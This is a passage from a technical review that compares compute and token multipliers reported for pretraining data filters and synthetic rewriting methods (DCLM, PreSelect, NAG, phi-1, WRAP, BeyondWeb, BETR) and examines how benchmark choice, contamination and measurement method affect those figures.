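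DCLM's comparison with MAP-Neo has some of the same problems. DCLM's model scored 6.6 percentage points higher on MMLU with 40% less computation. Matching MAP-Neo's score would have taken even less, so the compute multiplier is at least about 1.7. This bound is lower than the Llama figure, but it doesn't depend on treating two slightly different scores as equal.

### Two selection methods tested on RefinedWeb

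Two more recent studies made controlled comparisons on RefinedWeb, an English web dataset already cleaned with rules and deduplication. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) introduced PreSelect, which selects text on which a model's loss is a good predictor of its benchmark scores. A one-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens chosen by PreSelect did better than the same model trained on the whole pool of 300 billion, so the token multiplier in this experiment was more than ten.

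The study also reports that models trained on text from DCLM's filter needed three times as many tokens as those trained on PreSelect's to get comparable results. This comparison is less informative because the cutoffs also differed. The 30 billion PreSelect tokens were the top 10% of the pool, while the 90 billion from DCLM's filter were the top 30%. Lower-ranked text is presumably worse, so the looser cutoff may explain some of the factor of three. When both methods selected the same amount of text, PreSelect's advantage was a little over two percentage points.

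A similar problem affects *TBDFiltering* (2026), which trained Gemma 3 models of several sizes from scratch on 172 billion tokens. Its filtered text clearly beat random samples on eight tasks and also beat text chosen by FineWeb-Edu's method. But the two filters used different language models to score the pages. The paper calls this second comparison inconclusive because the better scorer could be responsible for the difference.

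*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) selected text for particular benchmarks with a method called NAG. NAG runs an existing language model on every page and records the 20 or so neurons in each layer that contribute most to that layer's output. It does the same for example questions from a benchmark, then keeps the 20% of pages whose recorded neurons overlap most with those of the examples. The study trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens each, selected from a pool of 150 billion.

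NAG's average compute multipliers were between 1.27 and 2.42 over three baselines applied to the same pool: a random sample, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the Apple study's method. The largest multiplier on any single benchmark was 3.7 over the random sample, on a test of choosing the right ending for a story. Across five training runs of the random baseline, the standard deviation was at most 0.55 points on every benchmark, so the gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

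These figures come from specialized models, each trained on a separate dataset for one benchmark. With a single dataset for all six benchmarks, the average gain over random text fell from 4.9 to 3.6 percentage points.

NAG's multiplier is about two and PreSelect's is more than ten, although both studies used RefinedWeb, models of about a billion parameters and 30 billion selected tokens. Different benchmarks and cutoffs may explain part of the gap, but the way each multiplier was measured probably matters more. All of NAG's main runs stopped at 30 billion tokens, and the baseline trained on randomly selected text never caught up with the NAG model. NAG's multipliers apparently come from how early its model reached the baseline's scores, when the model's learning rate was still high. PreSelect's figure comes from training the baseline on more tokens.

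A separate experiment in the NAG study allows a rough check. On HellaSwag, the model of 1.2 billion parameters scored 51.6% with random text and 60.6% with NAG. A model of 7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion random tokens, which takes 19 times the computation, scored 63.0%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, random text would need about ten times the computation to reach 60.6%. The study's own multipliers for HellaSwag range from 1.54 to 2.65. Two points are too few for a reliable curve, and the larger run drew on a larger pool, but the result suggests the same data can have a multiplier of two or ten depending on which run the researchers extend.

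Selection also takes significant compute at this scale. Running a model on a token takes about two operations per parameter, so scoring 150 billion tokens with NAG's 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with about 2.2 × 10²⁰ for the training run itself. A developer training a single small model would therefore save no compute at a multiplier of 2.42. Selection saves compute when a developer reuses the scores for other benchmarks, as the study suggests, or trains a much larger model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier takes about 400 hours on an H100 processor per trillion tokens, compared with about 1,300 for NAG.

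The study's baseline runs also tested FineWeb-Edu's classifier on RefinedWeb, keeping the top 20%. Filtering raised the score on MMLU from 30.2% to 32.8%, on the harder ARC questions from 28.5% to 34.3%, and on HellaSwag from 51.6% to 55.3%. FineWeb-Edu, however, did slightly worse than FineWeb on HellaSwag. The looser cutoff and shorter run may explain the difference, but the pool may also explain it. Penedo and colleagues had already applied extra rules to FineWeb, some of them taken from C4 because C4 did well on HellaSwag. On RefinedWeb, the classifier may have removed junk that those rules had already removed from FineWeb. If so, a filter's multiplier depends on the pool, even when performance is measured the same way.

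### The multipliers side by side

| Curated text | Reference | Measure | Scale | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | MMLU | 1.7B parameters, 38B curated tokens | 7.9 to 9.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | C4 or Dolma | Reported only as "performance" | 1.8B parameters, runs of 350B tokens | Up to 10 |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | MMLU | 1.7B parameters, 38B curated tokens | At least about 9 (inferred) |
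| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb | HellaSwag | 1.8B parameters, 350B tokens | Slightly below 1 (inferred) |
| DCLM-Baseline | Its unfiltered pool | Ten benchmarks | Compute-optimal runs | About 2.2 in compute (inferred) |
| DCLM's final model | Llama 3 8B | 53 tasks | 7B parameters, 2.6T tokens | 6.6 in compute, 5.8 in tokens |
| PreSelect | Unselected RefinedWeb | Several benchmarks | 1B parameters, 30B curated tokens | More than 10 |
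| PreSelect | DCLM's filter, looser cutoff | Several benchmarks | 1B parameters, 30B curated tokens | About 3 |
| NAG | Random text and two other filters | Six benchmarks, one model for each | 1.2B parameters, up to 30B tokens | 1.27 to 2.42 |

Only the two rows that compare FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb are directly comparable, since they differ only in the benchmark. The Matrix row has the same benchmark and scale as the first of these, so those two rows can be used to compare Matrix and FineWeb as references. PreSelect and NAG are both compared with unselected RefinedWeb at nearly the same scale, but they use different benchmarks and cutoffs and apparently measure in opposite directions. DCLM-Baseline's estimate of 2.2 can't be ranked against FineWeb-Edu's nine because the pools and benchmarks both differ. The Llama 3 row isn't comparable with any of the others.

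## How much is textbook-style and rewritten text worth?

Filters choose among pages that people have already written. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which a language model writes from scratch or by rewriting existing pages. Researchers have reported multipliers of 3 to 15 for such text. These figures reflect more than the quality of the source text, because the language model also adds knowledge and computation.

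### phi-1

In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued for textbook-style data using phi-1, Microsoft's 1.3-billion-parameter model for writing Python code. They started with 35 billion tokens of public code and had GPT-4 rate the educational value of about 100,000 samples. A classifier trained on these ratings kept about 6 billion tokens. GPT-3.5 then wrote just under a billion tokens of Python textbooks and 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. They trained phi-1 for about eight passes over the filtered code and textbooks, just over 50 billion tokens in total, then fine-tuned it on the exercises.

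phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 tasks in which a model completes a short Python function from a description. StarCoder, an open model with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, solved 33.6%. By C = 6ND, StarCoder's training took more than 200 times as much computation.

The comparison of phi-1 with StarCoder, like that of DCLM with Llama 3, doesn't isolate the effect of the data, so the ratio isn't a multiplier. StarCoder's training data also covered many other programming languages. The exercises used to fine-tune phi-1 matter even more, because they have the same format as HumanEval. Before that fine-tuning, phi-1 scored 29%, below StarCoder.

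An internal ablation with a 350-million-parameter model is better evidence. Trained on unfiltered code, the model leveled off at 12.19% on HumanEval after about 200 billion tokens. Trained on filtered code, it reached 17.68% after about 75 billion. The filter's token multiplier on this benchmark is therefore at least 2.7, and it could be much higher, since the filtered run probably passed 12.19% early. Both runs repeated their data. If we count only unique tokens, 6 billion filtered tokens did better than 35 billion unfiltered ones, so the multiplier is at least about six.

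Adding the synthetic textbooks raised the score to 20.12%, from 29 to 33 of the test's 164 problems solved. Chance alone can move a score in this range by about five problems, so the ablation supports a multiplier for the filter but not for the textbooks.

The exercises might also have contained versions of the test problems. Gunasekar and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four matches, all false positives. Because such a search misses reworded problems, they also compared the meaning and structure of the code. By their loosest criterion, 116 of the 164 test problems had a close match among the exercises. phi-1 solved 59.5% of these, compared with 45.7% for StarCoder with a helpful prompt. On the other 48 problems, StarCoder scored slightly higher, with 31.2% to phi-1's 29.2%.

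To address the contamination concern, the team removed the 40% of exercises closest to the test and retrained the model, which scored 45.1%, still above StarCoder's 41.5%. Copied answers therefore don't explain phi-1's result, though practice on similar problems explains most of its lead.

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) extended the approach to common sense and general language with phi-1.5. A version trained only on filtered web text beat existing models of similar size. With synthetic text added, it matched models five times larger. This factor of five compares parameter counts across different developers' models, so it isn't a token multiplier either.

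### Cosmopedia

Microsoft withheld some details of how it generated the textbooks. Hugging Face built an open counterpart, Cosmopedia, by having the model Mixtral-8x7B write more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories on topics drawn from the web.

In one test, Cosmopedia on its own was worth less per token than well-filtered web text. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained identical 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on Cosmopedia averaged 10.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for DCLM and 11.8 for the FineWeb pages with the highest educational scores. Most of the team works at Hugging Face, which created Cosmopedia, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

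Cosmopedia is more useful as half of a mixture. In a test by the data company Datology AI, replacing a second pass over good web text with Cosmopedia raised a small model's average score from 45.5% to about 47%. Using plain summaries of web pages instead, written by a smaller model than the one that wrote Cosmopedia, came within half a percentage point of that. Most of the benefit apparently didn't require a large model to write textbooks from scratch.

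### Rewriting web pages

Rewriting is meant to keep a page's content and change its wording or format. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) describe a version called WRAP. They used the open model Mistral-7B to rewrite pages from C4 in several styles, including a Wikipedia style and a question-and-answer format, and mixed the results with the original pages in equal parts. They report that this made training about three times faster.

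The WRAP results also give a multiplier of 15. After 10 billion tokens, the WRAP model had a lower average perplexity on the Pile, a collection of text from many kinds of sources, than a C4 model had after 150 billion. On some of these sources, such as scientific papers, WRAP cut perplexity by a factor of nearly three, which weighs heavily in the average. On held-out C4 text, the WRAP model was slightly worse, so by that measure the multiplier is below one.

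On eight general tasks, a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4% with WRAP and 47.4% with the same 85 billion tokens of C4 alone. Doubling the amount of C4 didn't raise the average (47.3%), so the final scores can't give a finite multiplier. The factor of three apparently comes from how early in training the WRAP model reached the C4 model's score.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied how the gain depends on the mixture. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens, with unfiltered Common Crawl text as the reference, and measured loss on a varied set of English text. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speed-up.

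Together, these two results mean that a rewritten token has no fixed value, and that the multiplier is a property of the whole mixture. If each natural token in the mixture still counts as one, each rewritten token would have to be worth between 13 and 28 natural tokens to produce the observed speed-up. Yet a dataset of only rewritten tokens is worth no more than natural text.

Textbook-style text did worse in the same study. Training on it alone gave a notably higher loss than training on natural text. A mixture with one-third textbooks reached a lower loss than natural text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

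The factor of 5 to 10 probably relies partly on extrapolation. Since the longest runs used 200 billion tokens, the experiment could directly show a tenfold saving only for mixtures of up to 20 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 8 trillion. For most mixtures, those curves also level off at a lower loss than the curve for natural text. If that is right, the multiplier eventually grows without bound. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) also found that rewriting changes the exponents of the scaling law, which a constant multiplier would not do.

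### BeyondWeb

The largest recent claim is for BeyondWeb, a rewriting method from Datology AI, which sells data curation. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on BeyondWeb data needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the average score the same model reached with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, an open web dataset. The paper counts this as a 7.7-fold speed-up. Compared with the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's web dataset, the reported speed-up was 2.7-fold. The paper also reports that the 8-billion-parameter model beat the baselines on 13 of 14 tasks, so the gain isn't due to one or two unusual benchmarks.

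A good part of the 7.7 probably comes from the choice of reference. Datology AI chose RedPajama because its creators had curated it very little, whereas BeyondWeb's rewriting started from a high-quality selection of DCLM, so the factor includes the effects of both filtering and rewriting. Dividing it by the 2.2 estimated above for DCLM's filter would leave about 3.5 for everything else, but this is only a guess because the pools and benchmarks differ so much.

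Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Datology AI hasn't released the dataset. Niklaus and colleagues came closest to an independent check by testing two prompts the company had published, one for summarizing pages and one for continuing them. The resulting models scored 13.0 and 13.7, no better than DCLM's 13.8. But Datology AI uses these prompts as simple baselines, so the result is weak evidence about its full method.

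The same study does support the general idea. Rewriting pages as tables, tutorials, lists of questions or math problems gave scores of 14.3 to 15.3, and the best combination of format and generator reached 17.2. Changing the random seed moved scores by less than half a point. These scores are improvements over a strong filtered dataset, but Niklaus and colleagues didn't convert the gains into tokens, so the results can't confirm a factor of 7.7. They also used the best-performing formats to build a dataset called FinePhrase.

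### Knowledge from the generating model

A language model that generates training text has usually learned from trillions of tokens, and some of that knowledge can end up in its output. The new model, or student, then benefits indirectly from the generator's training data. This was part of the design of phi-1's textbooks, since GPT-3.5 supplied their content. With rewriting, the content is supposed to come from the source page.

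Maini and colleagues checked for such leakage by comparing numerical representations of the meaning of 1,000 rewritten samples and their originals. The pairs were very similar, so the team concluded that rewriting hadn't added information. But this method could easily miss a corrected fact. WRAP's largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where the score rose from 34.1% to 40.6%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have corrected misconceptions. TruthfulQA alone accounts for about 40% of WRAP's average gain on the eight general tasks.

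Datology AI ran into the same problem. A model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text and 10 billion tokens of machine-written continuations did as well as one trained on 20 billion tokens of web text. The company acknowledges that the model that wrote the continuations may have added knowledge from its own training.

Small generators also make things up. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) had a one-billion-parameter model turn documents into questions and answers. It gave wrong or unsupported answers 57% of the time.

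If the generator's knowledge were the main source of the gains, more knowledgeable generators should produce better training text. Mostly they don't:

- Kang and colleagues found that text from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was no better than text from an 8-billion-parameter one, and sometimes worse.
- Niklaus and colleagues got a score of 15.3 with a one-billion-parameter Gemma model as the generator and 14.8 with a 27-billion-parameter one.
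- Of four generators that Datology AI tested, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training text.

Yu and Xiong offer more direct evidence. They trained their generator with a reward for staying faithful to the source, which raised the share of faithful question-and-answer rewrites to 96%. The generator's rewrites gave a small model that was short of data 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the original text did. Without the reward, the factor fell to 2.1. Unsupported additions evidently did more harm than good, at least with a generator this small.

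These results make it unlikely that the gains come mainly from the extra knowledge of large generators. Knowledge that all the generators share could still contribute, because even a small generator has typically been trained on far more text than the students in these experiments. A cleaner test would use a generator trained only on the student's own data pool, which none of these studies did.

Rewriting may also help by restating the same facts in different ways. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives this as a likely reason for Nemotron-CC's quality, citing earlier experiments in which models could reliably recall a fact only after seeing it in varied forms.

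### Text that resembles the test

Many rewriting prompts produce text in the question-and-answer format that benchmarks use. In Niklaus and colleagues' experiments, rewriting pages as tables followed by a question raised the score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by 18.7 points over DCLM, while the score on HellaSwag fell from 9.3 to 7.7. They warn against confusing general data quality with "benchmark-format alignment". They also checked for contamination and found slightly less overlap with test questions in the rewritten text than in its source, but they searched for shared word sequences, so they could have missed paraphrases.

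Format can't be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues measured their speed-up by the loss on ordinary English text, where imitating a quiz is of little use. When Datology AI raised the share of natural conversational text in a web dataset from about 4% to 50%, the average score rose by only 0.9 points.

*It's All Training* (2026) tested the objection by further training web-text models to answer questions. They still scored 11 to 17 points lower than an otherwise identical model trained on the synthetic dataset SYNTH. But the web-text models also remained at chance on MMLU, and in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, SYNTH scored 10.0 and DCLM scored 13.8. Whether SYNTH looks better or worse than web text seems to depend on the reference data and the test.

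### The cost of generation

The reported speed-ups for WRAP and BeyondWeb leave out the computation needed to generate the text. For WRAP, generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU-hours. Maini and colleagues estimate that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, although the training speed they give implies closer to 11,000. Either way, a threefold speed-up in a single run of this size saves less computation than was used to generate the text.

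They reply that a smaller rewriting model would cut the computing time by a factor of three with similar results, that faster generation software could cut it by another factor of three to five, and that developers can reuse the text for many models. Later work supports the point about smaller rewriting models. REWIRE, another rewritten dataset, took about 352,000 GPU-hours for 400 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model, while FinePhrase took about 14,700 GPU-hours for 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

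The most convincing reply comes from *RePro* (2025), an earlier rewriting method from Yu and Xiong. They compared it, on a one-billion-parameter model, with a baseline that used the same total computation, counting both rewriting and training. The baseline trained on 115.2 billion tokens by repeating the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original pool. RePro still did better in all five task categories.

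Generation also adds proportionally less computation for larger students. Suppose 40% of BeyondWeb's training text was synthetic, as in the company's tests of rival datasets, and an 8-billion-parameter model wrote it from sources about as long as its output. Generation would then add about 27% to the computation of the 23.2-billion-token run, and the compute multiplier would fall from 7.7 to about 6. The multiplier would be lower still if measured in GPU-hours, because generating text uses processors less efficiently than training does.

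### Human tokens and training tokens

A filter's multiplier compares one set of human-written text with another. A multiplier for rewriting also includes the effects of the generating model's knowledge and computation, the new format, and repeated exposure to the same facts, none of which improves the human text itself. The multiplier also depends on whether its denominator counts human tokens or training tokens.

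Yu and Xiong measured how much this matters by giving each model a small amount of text from DCLM-Baseline and rewriting it repeatedly as training progressed. They measured effective tokens against a single pass over fresh human text, using average benchmark score. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Parameters | Human tokens available | Training tokens, with repeats | Effective tokens | Multiplier over repetition | Effective tokens per human token | Effective tokens per training token |
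|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4B | 13.1B | 9.9B | 3.4 | 25 | 0.76 |
| 400 million | 0.8B | 48.0B | 34.1B | 5.2 | 43 | 0.71 |
| 400 million | 1.2B | 61.2B | 67.6B | 8.6 | 56 | 1.10 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2B | 56.8B | 57.4B | 3.7 | 26 | 1.01 |
| 2 billion | 4.0B | 69.9B | 73.9B | 3.4 | 18 | 1.06 |

The single run in the second row has a multiplier of 43, 5.2 or 0.71. Repeating the 0.8 billion tokens without rewriting them gave 6.6 billion effective tokens, so repetition accounts for a factor of about eight in the 43. In the last three rows, the rewritten text beat the longest run on fresh text, so those effective-token counts are extrapolated.

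The figure per human token matters most to a developer who is running out of text. The last column is more relevant to one with plenty of text but limited compute, and its values are close to one even before counting the compute used for rewriting.

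## Does the multiplier depend on the benchmark?

Yu and Xiong's effective-token counts, like many other multipliers, come from an average over several benchmarks. An average can hide large differences between benchmarks, as FineWeb-Edu's results on MMLU and HellaSwag show. The most systematic evidence is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study whose filter, BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), selects web pages that resemble benchmark questions.

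### How BETR chooses pages

The team took questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions. It used an embedding model to rank a sample of web pages by their similarity to each example, then scored each page based on its best rank for any one example, so a page had to match only one example closely to score well. When the team instead rewarded pages for being fairly similar to many examples, the average benchmark score fell from 62.2% to 58.2%.

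Finally, the team trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the sampled pages and ran it on the whole pool. A more direct approach is to train the classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. That task is so easy that the classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but the text it selected gave a score of only 59.7%.

The team targeted ten common benchmarks and compared BETR with other filters on two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb is Common Crawl text after rule-based cleaning and deduplication. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them rewritten by language models. For each combination of pool and filter, the team trained 53 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters, more than 500 models in all. The runs used roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. The team then used two-stage fits to estimate the compute multiplier on each benchmark, assuming compute-optimal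 training.

### Ten benchmarks, ten multipliers

On Nemotron-CC, BETR's compute multiplier over no filtering was 4.7 for the ten benchmarks together. On individual benchmarks it ranged from 1.8 to 10.4.

| Benchmark | DCLM's filter, DCLM-RefinedWeb | DCLM's filter, Nemotron-CC | BETR, DCLM-RefinedWeb | BETR, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 10.2 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
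| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 8.7 | 3.1 | 13.8 | 8.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| SciQ (science) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 5.7 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| WebQuestions (simple facts) | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
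| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| All ten | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The team suggests that filtering helps most when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as with science facts, and least when it is spread through ordinary writing, as with pronouns. Some results don't fit this explanation, since TriviaQA and WebQuestions test factual knowledge but have some of the lowest multipliers, while PIQA tests common sense and has one of the highest. PIQA's multiplier also depends heavily on the filter, and DCLM's filter gave no gain on it.

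The table also shows how much DCLM's filter adds to its own lightly cleaned pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb. BETR's multiplier on that pool was 4.7 over no filtering and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline, and dividing the two gives 2.6 for DCLM's filter. This division assumes that BETR's advantage over each alternative is about the same at every accuracy level, because otherwise the two averages aren't comparable. The paper's direct estimate is also 2.6, so the assumption introduces little error here. On Nemotron-CC, where BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline was 2.5, the division and the direct estimate both give 1.9. The paper's abstract reports a single multiplier of 2.1 for BETR over DCLM-Baseline, apparently an average over the two pools. The previous comparison of filters used that average to get its estimate of 2.2, which the separate figures of 2.6 and 1.9 should replace.

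The same filter is probably worth less on Nemotron-CC because its unfiltered text is already better. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion unfiltered tokens averaged 59.5% with Nemotron-CC and 56.0% with DCLM-RefinedWeb. With only the human-written part of Nemotron-CC, the average was 55.6%, so the rewritten text accounts for the difference.

The format of a single benchmark can also change how two selection methods compare. For the MMLU multipliers, the team scored each model on the probability it gave to the text of each answer. BETR and DCLM's filter both had a multiplier of 5.7 on DCLM-RefinedWeb when scored this way. The standard test requires a letter from A to D, a format that small models handle erratically. On that test, 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens scored 48.9% with BETR, 52.8% with DCLM's filter, and 27.4% with unfiltered text, which is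 barely above chance.

### A check without fitted curves

The team also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens. If a model trained on 140 billion filtered tokens matches one trained on 1.4 trillion unfiltered tokens, the token multiplier is ten, and no curve fitting is necessary.

By this test, BETR's multiplier on Nemotron-CC is above ten for ARC-Easy (83.4% for the filtered model and 82.2% for the unfiltered one) and PIQA (81.6% and 80.9%), and below ten for WebQuestions (25.3% and 27.6%). These results are broadly consistent with the fitted multipliers, except on Winogrande, where the scores (72.2% and 72.1%) imply a multiplier of about ten but the fitted multiplier is 1.8.

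Noise may explain part of this discrepancy. Across ten training runs on one dataset, the standard deviation on Winogrande was 1.15 points, while training on ten times as much unfiltered text raised the score by only 4.2 points. Lowering the filtered model's score by one standard deviation would reduce the multiplier from ten to between five and six. HellaSwag scores vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points.

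Averaged over the ten benchmarks, the filtered model scored 64.6% and the unfiltered one 64.9%. Interpolating between the two unfiltered runs gives a token multiplier of about nine, nearly twice the compute multiplier of 4.7. The two multipliers would be equal if filtering only multiplied D, so the gap is another sign that filtering does more than that. But the 4.7 is an average over mostly smaller runs, so the gap could also come from the multiplier changing with scale.

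### Changing the target

The team next aimed BETR at one benchmark at a time, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb for each. Every model had the best score, or tied for it, on its own target. Many did worse on other benchmarks than a model trained on unfiltered text. Targeting MMLU raised the MMLU score from 27.4% to 53.0%, but lowered HellaSwag from 56.1% to 50.8% and Lambada from 71.2% to 59.2%. Targeting PIQA raised PIQA by 4.4 points and cut the TriviaQA score almost in half, from 33.7% to 17.3%. A selected token was therefore worth more than one unfiltered token on the target benchmark and less than one on these other tests.

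Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses, but only on those ten. The team also tested the same models on 39 other benchmarks, covering reading comprehension, common sense, arithmetic, logic puzzles and other skills, and built a version of BETR that targeted those 39 instead. The table shows the average scores, in percent, of 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

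| Filter | Ten core tests, DCLM-RefinedWeb | 39 other tests, DCLM-RefinedWeb | Ten core tests, Nemotron-CC | 39 other tests, Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |

BETR's original version ranks first on the ten benchmarks it targeted but third on the other 39. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, it only matches unfiltered text on those 39, so the same dataset has a compute multiplier of 4.7 on one set of tests and about one on another. On the subset that involves arithmetic, logic and algorithms, it scored 20.8%, compared with 22.5% for unfiltered text. The filter did better on Nemotron-CC, where it gained 3.5 points over unfiltered text on the 39 tests.

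The Apple team describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) had already suggested the same explanation for a related result, in which stricter filtering with a simple quality classifier improved models up to a point and then made them worse. Developers can also optimize for a benchmark unintentionally, by trying many filters and keeping the one with the best scores. That filter will tend to suit the benchmarks they used, so a multiplier measured on those benchmarks is probably too high for other tasks.

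### Leaked questions and familiar tasks

A filter that favors text resembling a test may also favor copies of the test itself. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) measured this risk in *Gaperon*, a paper on a family of French and English language models. They mixed 35 benchmark questions, with answers, into 99,965 ordinary web pages and ran several quality classifiers on the result. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of math word problems, in the top 5%. A filter that keeps only that 5% would make any leaked copies about 20 times more common in the training text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions highly, though less consistently.

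Leaks do occur. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model that used DCLM's filter, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. But models from other developers, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, also did better on the matched questions. Those questions may be easier, or those models' training data may have contained copies too.

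In the Apple study, removing from DCLM-RefinedWeb the passages that overlapped with the benchmarks lowered BETR's average score by only 0.2 points, and using test questions instead of training questions as targets raised it by 0.1. Exact copies of benchmark questions therefore explain very little of BETR's gain, although the overlap search could have missed reworded ones.

A model can also benefit from legitimate practice. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish leaked answers from "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of the evaluation to shape the training. Newer models appear to score higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of compute. When they gave all the models the same practice by fine-tuning them on similar tasks, the difference disappeared. Some of the compute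 multiplier between two datasets could likewise reflect how much practice each one contains. Fine-tuning the models trained on each dataset on the same practice questions before the test would help separate the effect of practice from the rest of the multiplier.

Gaperon tried to avoid this problem by filtering pages with a classifier that rates accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness. Its models wrote better text than comparable models, according to a language model acting as judge, but scored lower on benchmarks. This suggests that a dataset's ranking could change if researchers measured writing quality instead of benchmark scores. But the filter may not be responsible for the low scores. In a test of 1.5-billion-parameter models, each trained on 50 billion English tokens, those trained on the classifier's top 10% of pages did about as well on five benchmarks as those trained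 on FineWeb-Edu. The finished models also differed from their competitors in many other ways, including the large share of French in their training data.

### What a quality classifier selects

Many filters, like DCLM's, rely on a classifier trained with a small set of trusted text. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that the selected pages often don't resemble the trusted text, and that training a model on them often doesn't make it better at predicting that text.

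One study trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered with several different trusted sets. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose. For most of the trusted sets, loss on the trusted text fell at first and then rose. With the strictest filters, some models predicted the trusted text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool. In those cases, the same dataset had a multiplier above one by benchmark accuracy and below one by loss on the trusted text that defined its quality.

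The explanation lies in how the classifier scores a page x. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of trusted and ordinary pages gives it the score

s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x)),

where p_T(x) is how likely the page is to occur in the trusted set and p_W(x) is how likely it is to occur in the web pool. The score rises with the ratio p_T/p_W. A high score can therefore mean that a page is rare on the web, even if it is also fairly rare in the trusted set.

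Suppose everyday advice makes up 20% of the trusted set and 10% of the pool, while physics explanations make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.01% of the pool. The ratio of the two shares is 2 for advice and 100 for physics. The filter therefore ranks physics higher, even though advice is 20 times more common in the text it is meant to match. If the cutoff is strict enough to exclude advice, the model will probably get worse at predicting advice, which is a fifth of the trusted set.

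To test this explanation, Nait Saada and colleagues divided a trusted set into ten groups by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring group and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring group was also the most similar to ARC-Easy. In effect, the filter selects from the trusted set as well as from the web, and the part of the trusted set it selects happens to suit the benchmarks.

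They also compared the classifier with a method that samples web pages to match the trusted set's overall mix. When the trusted set was a large collection of instructions and answers, matching gave a lower loss on the trusted text than the classifier did, but also a lower ARC-Easy score. When the trusted set was ARC-Easy itself, matching gave the better ARC-Easy score. Matching works well if the trusted text is the test, but a classifier can do better if the trusted text only approximates the test.

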